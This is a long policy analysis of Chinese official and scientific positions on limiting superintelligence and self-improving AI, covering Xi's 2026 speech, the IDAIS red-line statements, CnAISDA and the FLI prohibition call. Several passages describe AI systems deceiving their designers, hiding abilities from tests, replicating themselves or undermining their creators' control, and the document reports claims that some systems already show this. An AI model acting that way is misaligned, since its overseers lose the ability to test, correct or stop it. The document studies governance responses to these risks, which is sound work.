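# Chinese official and expert positions on limiting superintelligence and self-improving AI

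## What a limit on superintelligence would cover, and who speaks for China

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying, some by using AI to do the research that produces the next AI. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and politicians have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, slowing it or attaching conditions to it. An international limit would achieve little without China, whose best models now approach the best American ones.

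In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping expressed both halves of the Chinese position, controlling AI and developing it. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He also described AI as a new engine of world growth, praised open source, and said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least one trillion yuan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, found the remarks on control encouraging and placed them first in its collection of hopeful statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

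Xi did not mention superintelligence or self-improving AI, and one can call for control over AI without wanting to limit how capable it becomes. The encouragement may still turn out to be justified. Interpreting a Chinese speaker's statement requires knowing which limit it describes and how much authority the speaker has.

### The terms in English and Chinese

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is broader because 通用 also means "general-purpose". Some Chinese documents use the term for any model that can do many tasks, so a plan to develop 通用人工智能 may only involve building better chatbots.

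Superintelligence is 超级智能 or 超级人工智能 in Chinese, and Chinese scholars use the word much as English-speaking ones do. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report for the Shanghai conference, refers to an "age of superintelligence" in its title. English usage is also inconsistent, and the White House has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. The report's lead author, the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, had earlier criticised the common view that narrow AI grows into general intelligence and then into superintelligence through steady improvement of the same tool. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, Yang (2025) argues that this development has breaks, including one where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. The dispute matters for drafting a limit because any cut-off would be arbitrary if development were continuous, but a limit could be set at a break if one exists.

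Automated AI research is AI doing the research and engineering that improves AI, with or without people directing it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from American AI companies and universities. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up each researcher's work, then takes over whole sub-tasks while people still set the overall direction, and eventually runs complete research cycles alone, with people becoming the bottleneck.

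Automated AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进), a loop in which an AI designs and trains a better AI, which does the same in turn, with less and less human work. It is hard to say where automated research ends and the loop begins. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which starting the loop would make sense, but whose members soon noticed that they had different things in mind. If the loop counts even when people still do some of the steps, then by Conitzer's account it already seems to be running. If AI does all the work and people only supply hardware and approve proposals, they may end up approving proposals they no longer understand.

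Chinese terms for safety are harder to translate than those for intelligence. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (DigiChina, 2025) points out that 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who calls for "AI safety" may therefore mean protection against hackers. "Controllable" (可控) is even more ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings. "Loss of control" (失控) comes closer to what AI safety researchers fear, and Arcesati knows of no time before the speech when Xi used it specifically about AI.

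"Red line" (红线) can be a technical term or a slogan. Field and colleagues defined it for their interviewees as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. In an interview that People's Daily (2026) printed after the Shanghai conference, Zhu Konglin used the phrase for the principle that AI should always serve people and never dominate them. It would be hard to test whether a company had crossed that line.

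### Five kinds of limit, tried on one company

Suppose a company lets its best model do most of the research for its next one. The model proposes experiments, writes the code, starts training runs, reads the results and decides what to try next. A few dozen engineers set the goal, approve the largest runs and buy the chips. Nobody outside the company has access to the model.

| Limit | What it forbids | Does it stop the company? |
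|---|---|---|
| Rule on use | Particular uses or outputs of AI | No |
| Red line on behaviour | Named acts by an AI system, such as deceiving its developers | Only if the model commits such an act |
| Ban on unsupervised self-improvement | AI improving AI without human approval | Depends on what counts as approval |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI above a stated level of ability | Not until the work reaches that level, unless the ban also covers attempts |
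| Pause of all frontier AI | Training any model more capable than today's best | Yes, if the next model would be one |

China already regulates how AI is used. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a 2022 regulation that makes companies label synthetic media and a 2023 regulation that makes providers of generative AI evaluate their systems, chiefly for politically sensitive content. Neither was written for research models inside a laboratory, which may matter most. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

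A red line on behaviour applies inside the laboratory, but it restricts what the model does without limiting how capable it becomes. The company could keep making the model more capable for years, provided the model never hid a result or copied itself to an outside server, and someone monitored it closely enough to know.

The ban on unsupervised self-improvement is the one where the imagined company's compliance depends on the wording. A statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in 2024 includes the line "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The company could argue that it complies because engineers approve the largest runs. A strict inspector would answer that the model makes hundreds of smaller improvements between approvals. Even requiring approval for every change might provide little control. Conitzer draws a comparison with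 a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it harder to overrule a superhuman system's favourable assessment of its successor.

A ban on superintelligence could take effect too late. The company breaks no rule while its models stay below the line, but if the loop works as its enthusiasts hope, they could cross it quickly, before anyone has measured the change. Supporters of the ban therefore have a reason to want a limit on the loop as well. The pause avoids this problem by stopping everyone at the frontier, but it would cost companies far more, and it is unclear how it would apply to China. If "frontier" means the best models in the world, a Chinese company some months behind could keep its loop running until it caught up.

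The list runs roughly from the smallest restriction to the largest, but accepting one limit does not mean accepting the milder ones. For example, a government might ban superintelligence but allow small self-improving systems. The two bans in the middle are both ceilings, because companies could still build and sell AI below the limit.

### How much a Chinese statement weighs

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, held that the authority of an official comment depends on where its issuer sits in the institutional hierarchy. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment set out the resulting ranking, which journalists know through The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Miller and Swaine were mainly concerned with media commentary, but standards committees, laboratories and companies also make statements about AI.

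| Source | Weight | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches | Highest; they set the direction | No company directly, but Party and government bodies have to act on them |
| Party and State Council documents | Highest in written form | Party decisions bind Party bodies; State Council plans bind ministries and provinces; State Council regulations bind companies too |
| Ministries | High within their own field | Regulations bind companies; ethical norms and diplomatic initiatives do not |
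| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Official technical opinion | Its frameworks bind nobody; mandatory standards bind companies |
| *People's Daily* and *Qiushi*, the Party's newspaper and theory journal | High for editorials, lower for pen-name essays, lower again for signed pieces and interviews | Nobody |
| *Global Times* | Low | Nobody |
| State-linked think tanks and CnAISDA | Advice from people with access | Nobody |
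| Individual scientists | Their own view, though some advise the government | Nobody |
| Companies | Good evidence of their own plans | Themselves, by voluntary pledge |

A statement's political weight often differs from its legal force. A company that ignores the labelling rule breaks the law, although no one would call that rule a statement of national strategy. Xi's remark on loss of control has the greatest political weight, but the imagined company's engineers can go on as before, at least until a ministry turns it into a regulation. China has no general AI law to fill this gap. In June 2026, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, described China as still researching legislation, with drafting to come. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina in July, called China's existing requirements on foundation models (the large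 general models beneath most AI products) modest.

Detailed statements tend to come from lower-ranking officials. At the Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party's leadership adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety but did not name the risks. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official later called for research on "frontier safety technology" in a signed *People's Daily* article, but he does not speak for the Central Committee.

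Summaries also need checking. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of Xi's Shanghai speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes his phrase about human control but omits his later remark about forestalling loss of control, the part that foreign specialists found new.

The most common mistake is to treat *Global Times* as an official voice. In 2016 *The Guardian* used a *Global Times* editorial to report that "state media" wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force. Miller considered nothing in the paper authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial venture and does not represent its parent, *People's Daily*. Essays published under pen names are harder to judge. Swaine first treated some of them as "quasi-authoritative" but later ranked them at the upper end of the non-authoritative sources.

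### One sentence in several mouths

Almost everyone in China who speaks on the subject would agree that AI must stay under human control. The Ministry of Science and Technology published a version of this principle in 2021, among ethical norms from an expert committee under Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It was then something for developers to bear in mind, and regulators worried mostly about online content. When Xi stated it in 2026, it was closer to an instruction to officials, since he tied it to laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

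Two days before Xi spoke, *Qiushi* published an essay under the pen name Wen Ping that gave the idea a different meaning. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans"), Wen Ping (2026) fears that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to the algorithm's output. Wen Ping's proposed remedies include ethics reviews, accountability for companies and better public understanding of AI. The essay assumes that technology will grow more powerful and argues that rules must keep pace.

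At the United Nations in 2023, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in April 2026 that no one has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. MIRI quotes both men side by side.

Wen Ping, Zhang and Zeng would each judge the company with the self-directed model differently. The company would meet Wen Ping's concern if its engineers still thought for themselves, and Zhang's if they could switch the model off. Zeng would want to know where the research is heading, and only his version comes close to a cap on ability. An executive of the company could use the same sentence to mean that an engineer can cancel a job.

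### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the hardest of these sources to classify. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up from 2023. It consists of eight existing institutions, which are Tsinghua and Peking universities; four research centres (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences); and two bodies under the industry ministry (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development). The association is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number and where Xue Lan and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao are based. Yao told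 a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who also works at Tsinghua, wrote that the association had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish what that support consists of or which ministry provides it. They found no dedicated staff, research team or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. They saw the association as a body built to represent China abroad, which also spared the government from choosing among rival institutions at home. Later in 2025, the same researchers' AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". In July 2026 the association organised a workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Yao presented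 progress there on automated safety testing of frontier models, though his Tsinghua team had done the work.

The association began in February 2025. DigiChina described its website and eight members on 6 February, and the public launch followed on 11 February alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, gives the same month and place. The October version of MIRI's memo also gives February, but the July 2026 version gives June 2025, a date that may come from the Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, which appeared on 16 June.

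At the Paris launch, CnAISDA shared a founding text in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. Both call for scientific consensus on risks and red lines. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (进行预警) of such systems and doesn't mention thresholds, which a regulator could enforce.

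## Red lines agreed by Chinese and Western scientists

Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist associated with CnAISDA, was discussing limits on AI with Western colleagues well before it existed. In October 2023 he convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Participants have met five times and issued a joint statement each time.

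The organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists everyone who signed the first four statements. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories of the fifth. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), by the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, gives the dates of the first meeting.

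| Meeting | Dates | Main Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Andrew Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | The same four, with Xue Lan; Fu Ying; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
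| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu; Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the AI company StepFun |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |

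Wei and Hu are the signatories closest to the government, because their academy belongs to the industry ministry, though nothing indicates that they signed on the ministry's behalf. Few signatories come from companies, and nobody from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, three of China's leading model developers, appears on the first four lists.

### From Ditchley to Beijing

At Ditchley the scientists asked governments to make developers register every model above a set level of ability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. They called on leading developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

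At this meeting, the scientists proposed red lines for the first time in the series, but they did not name any act or ability that would cross one. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. Before deploying a system, developers would have to prove that it would stay within the lines. For the most advanced models, they would also have to prove this during training.

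CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in both languages in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Chinese version is slightly firmer. In English, developers must demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, where the Chinese uses 将 ("will").

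Five months later in Beijing, the scientists drew up a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories called non-exhaustive:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should greatly increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
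- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

The rule against deception helps regulators enforce the other four, because testing a model for an ability reveals little if the model can hide it.

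The Beijing signatories kept the one-third target for safety spending and widened registration to cover large training runs as well as finished models. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also proposed making each country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules. They asked for "levers" that governments could use to restrict the distribution and operation of dangerous models, in place of the Ditchley demand to terminate every copy of an offending system.

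### What the self-improvement line forbids

In the original wording, no AI system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories added that this includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The rule therefore covers a model that trains a better model, even if its own code has not changed. Training a much weaker model appears to be allowed, even if that model then does useful work in the laboratory.

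Read literally, the words "be able to" rule out a system that could improve itself alone, even if it never does. That makes the line stricter than a rule on conduct and close to a limit on one kind of ability. The IDAIS organisers also read it this way, since they summarised the statement as a call to prohibit the development of AI that can autonomously replicate or improve. A company would probably prefer a looser reading, in which a model with the necessary skill is still not "able" to improve itself if engineers have blocked its access to the training computers.

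"Approval and assistance" requires people both to give permission and to do some of the work.

Suppose a model rewrites part of the software that runs it, and an engineer reviews, tests and installs the change. The red line permits this because the engineer approved the improvement and contributed to it. The case is less clear if the model could install the change itself and only company policy requires the engineer's sign-off. The model could then improve itself alone, which the red line, read literally, forbids. To comply, the company would at least have to remove the model's access so that only the engineer could install the change.

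A research run that people approve once and never inspect is harder to judge. Suppose engineers authorise a month of computing, which the model uses to try hundreds of changes to its own training method, keeping those that work. By the end it has improved, and nobody in the company can explain how. The company can show that it approved the run, but the signatories never specified whether approval must cover a run, a single change or a gain in ability. The requirement for human assistance is harder to meet, because the company's staff did nothing after the first day. It makes more sense to read this requirement as meaning that people must contribute to the improvement itself, in which case the uninspected run crosses the line. If supplying chips and electricity were enough, as the company might argue, every AI system would meet the requirement. A regulator would still have to decide how much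 people must contribute.

A model that designs, trains, tests and deploys its successor with no human help clearly crosses the line if nobody approved the project. It still crosses the line if the chief executive approved the whole project in writing, because the text also requires human assistance. Without the words "and assistance", that approval would be enough. A shortened version that mentions only approval is therefore much weaker than the text the scientists signed.

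None of these red lines limits how capable AI may become when people take part in building it. Engineers who used AI to help them build superintelligence would not cross the self-improvement line, although the resulting system might well cross the lines on deception or cyberattacks. A separate statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence itself.

### How the requests changed after Beijing

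IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, kept the red line on self-improvement and added more controls. It asked frontier developers to prove to their own governments that nothing they build or release would cross red lines like those drawn up in Beijing. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to persuade the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training.

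That last power would apply to a company that lets its best model do most of the research for the next one. Once the model passed a threshold, the company could no longer rely on its own engineers' approval, even if it never released the model. The Venice signatories also made the request closest to a general ceiling. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". They did not specify how capable such a model would be.

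The signatories changed some of the earlier requests. Registration became one of a minimum set of safety measures that states would agree on through an international body. Shutdown became an automatic check that would turn a model off if someone used it outside the conditions covered by its safety case. The signatories dropped the one-third spending target and proposed global funds for safety and verification research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending. They also gave verification its own programme, covering independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, which was meant to eventually let states check one another's claims.

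By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists had become more worried about present systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, notes that earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, was among the signatories.

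The signatories called for safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, for research into AI that is safe by design, and for verifiable global red lines with an international body to coordinate them. According to a report on the Chinese portal NetEase, frontier models would also need a function that lets people switch them off at any time, which revived part of the Ditchley request.

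The organisers describe the Shanghai red lines as covering "actions AI must never take". Three of the five earlier Beijing lines, including the one on self-improvement, covered what a system is able to do. Inspectors may find conduct easier to define than ability, but the Beijing wording came closer to limiting how capable AI can become. Neither the organisers nor Concordia AI mention self-improvement in their summaries of the Shanghai requests, so that line seems to have become less prominent, even if the signatories still supported it.

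The requests in the London statement no longer included loss of control. The signatories focused on criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, and predicted that such groups would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, even with minimal resources of their own. The text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title refers to preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, among the future risks for which the present trouble in cybersecurity "should serve as a warning".

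The London requests are more detailed than those of earlier years. On cyberattacks, the scientists asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and to build their own capacity to test frontier models. On biology, they wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to research and adopt ways of removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data. The last request matters to Chinese companies because many of them publish their models' weights and cannot recall them.

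The London text is in one respect the toughest of the five, because it would have governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and fix them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". But delaying release would not restrict a model that its developer keeps for internal research. At Ditchley the scientists wanted proof of safety during training, and in Venice they suggested outside approval before training could continue. Either measure would constrain self-improvement inside a laboratory far more than the London compact would. The London signatories did not renounce these earlier proposals. They focused on cyber risks because they considered them most urgent, and called their measures "necessary but not sufficient".

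### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, has worked on turning red lines into tests. At the 2024 World AI Conference, its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. He also suggested yellow lines as warnings ahead of the red ones. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) later described the yellow line in almost the same terms as the Venice statement, with basic testing below it and stricter assurance above. Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which may explain the resemblance.

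In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, intended as a model for other developers. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The Beijing red line on copying and improvement thus became two subjects for testing, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. The framework uses the term "uncontrolled" where the Beijing text referred to "approval and assistance", and the new term is no easier to define.

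For each risk, evaluators place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. This is milder than the proposal at Ditchley to terminate any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. One red line in biology, for example, is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Evaluators look for signs of this with standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills.

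The laboratory published its first results alongside the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none of the 18 leading models evaluated had crossed a red line. Most had reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none had reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The evaluators acknowledged that limits in their methods could have affected the accuracy of these ratings.

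The reassuring results are now out of date. Nine months later, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, which is hard to reconcile with a green rating for cyberattacks. The green rating for uncontrolled AI research is just as old and provides little information about models released since.

Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.AI, has since helped to write its own risk framework. Its chief executive had signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice. In November 2026, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The document describes Z.AI as a company dedicated to developing AGI, so the company's managers evidently see no conflict between that goal and publishing a risk framework.

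### Lines that bind nobody

None of these texts is binding on companies or governments. At such meetings, scientists and policymakers from many countries nod at Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that this apparent consensus hides a paradox in how the world governs AI. In another essay, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, she says scientists should work out together what evidence a developer should provide before deployment. She also warns that deciding where the red lines go would remain political even with better verification.

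Events since 2024 partly support this objection. Eighteen months after the Beijing meeting, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal to governments, was still asking for an international agreement. A voluntary safety pledge by Chinese companies had 22 signatories by July 2025. Its updated text mentions risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI points out that it does not define them. Zeng, who signed three of the statements, has himself looked for something beyond red lines. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposes moving from preventing risks, which he labels passive, to actively improving how humans and AI live together.

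Supporters of the dialogues can reply that governments are unlikely to adopt a rule before experts on both sides agree on what it should cover. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines. The scientists then took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from one of the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account does not name the officials, and polite enthusiasm at a meeting with prominent scientists is weak evidence of government policy.

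Concern about self-improvement has reached at least one expert whom the Chinese leadership consults. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned that AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. He does not appear on any of the first four lists of signatories.

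*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a July 2026 article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. Agreement is likely to come more easily on keeping cyberweapons and engineered pathogens away from terrorists than on limiting self-improvement. Governments already want to keep these weapons from terrorists, and can do so without slowing their own research. The Beijing red line on self-improvement would require them to restrain their own leading laboratories, and the scientists' clearest statements in favour of it date from 2024.

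## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and its Chinese signatories

Three months after the Shanghai dialogue, two of the founders of IDAIS, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a shorter and more radical text. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025. The statement calls outright for prohibiting superintelligence, the kind of limit that the IDAIS statements had only approached. More than 800 people signed at the launch, and the count has since passed 71,000.

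### What the statement prohibits

In a single sentence, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

The sentence does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, uses a lower threshold, requiring AI to outperform all humans at only "most cognitive tasks". A model that beats every specialist at mathematics, programming, law and chemistry but cannot reliably read a technical drawing or run a project for a month might meet the press release's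 definition, but a company could build and sell it under the statement's own definition.

The prohibition is broad because it covers "development". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opens by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", but the statement would not let a company build superintelligence even if only its own researchers used it. A ban on deployment alone would allow this.

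"Development" also seems to include attempts to build superintelligence. A company that lets its best model do most of the research for the next one would arguably break the rule from the first day if its managers announced that they were aiming for superintelligence. A rival that ran the same experiments but described its goal as a better coding assistant would be much harder to accuse. Because the statement contains nothing about self-improvement, a regulator would have to judge the rival by its intentions or wait until its models came close to superintelligence.

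FLI doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, how inspectors would check compliance, or how many scientists must agree for a consensus to count as broad. Alongside the statement, it published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The second condition, public support, would be especially hard to judge in China, because the Party claims to speak for the public and officials could announce support without asking anyone.

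These gaps would be serious in a treaty, but FLI only wanted to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short text without technical thresholds is easier for a wide range of people to sign.

### How it differs from a pause

FLI had published an earlier open letter in March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Zeng Yi, who signed it, told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, that companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively with a technology whose risks nobody had prepared for. He considered a six-month pause necessary, but too short to think through the risks and guard against them.

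That letter used an existing model as its limit. Every developer at the frontier would have had to stop, whatever it was trying to build, and could have started again when the pause ended. The 2025 statement has no end date, and it sets the limit at a level of ability that no system has reached. A company could train a model better than today's best without breaking the prohibition, provided it was not working towards superintelligence.

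FLI stresses this difference. Hardin says the signatories favour controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, and are not trying to slow AI development. Stuart Russell, who signed, described the call as a demand for adequate safety measures and denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

The claim that AI development would not slow down is doubtful. Companies hope to reach superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models they sell, so the prohibition would begin to restrict their main product as those models approached superintelligence. The loss would depend on how much of AI's value comes from specialised tools and general models well below superintelligence.

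### Who signed from China

FLI's newsletter about the launch, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, names Yao alongside Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The evidence is weaker for two other people whom readers might expect among the signatories.

| Person | Posts | Ties to the state | Evidence of signing |
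|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and College of AI; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Works at a state university; helps lead CnAISDA | FLI and Asia Business Daily name him |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Chair professor at Tsinghua; founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research | Works at a state university; foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Asia Business Daily names him |
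| "Peng Zhang" | AI company executive, probably the head of Zhipu | Unclear while his identity is uncertain | FLI names him, but not his company |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; chair professor at Renmin University by July 2026 | Works at state institutions; helps lead CnAISDA | None |

The likeliest candidate for the "Peng Zhang" in FLI's newsletter is Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* quotes him, and he signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. The newsletter names only one other company executive, Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque, which suggests that FLI expected readers to recognise both. But Zhang Peng is a common name, and the newsletter gives no other detail that would identify him.

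If it was him, his signature would be the most surprising of the Chinese ones, because his company wants to build AGI and plans to develop models that train themselves. He could reply that AGI is below the level of AI that the call would prohibit. That defence would be weaker for self-training, which could take a company past AGI even if nobody had set out to build superintelligence.

Zeng is the Chinese scientist who has argued most publicly about superintelligence, but nothing shows that he signed this statement. MIRI lists him as a signatory of the 2023 pause letter and a 2023 statement on extinction risk, but not of the 2025 statement. When *China Daily* introduced his views on superintelligence, it mentioned the FLI letter in the sentence before his name but did not call him a signatory. Its editors probably would have done so if they had known he was one.

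None of these people is a government official. The Americans FLI advertised include a former national security adviser and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI was keen to show broad support, so it would very likely have named a Chinese official of similar rank if one had signed.

### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng has made his case in several places, including a briefing to the UN Security Council in July 2023, an interview in *People's Daily* on 9 January 2026 and a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains English excerpts from the interview. Taken together, his remarks form an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

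1. Superintelligence would not be a tool. It would resemble a living being, surpass people in every respect, develop a consciousness of its own and often think in ways people could not follow.
2. Nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical way of doing it.
3. Nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and finding one may take decades.
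4. Even small differences between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would amplify them.
5. Safety must therefore come first, even where safeguards make a model less capable.

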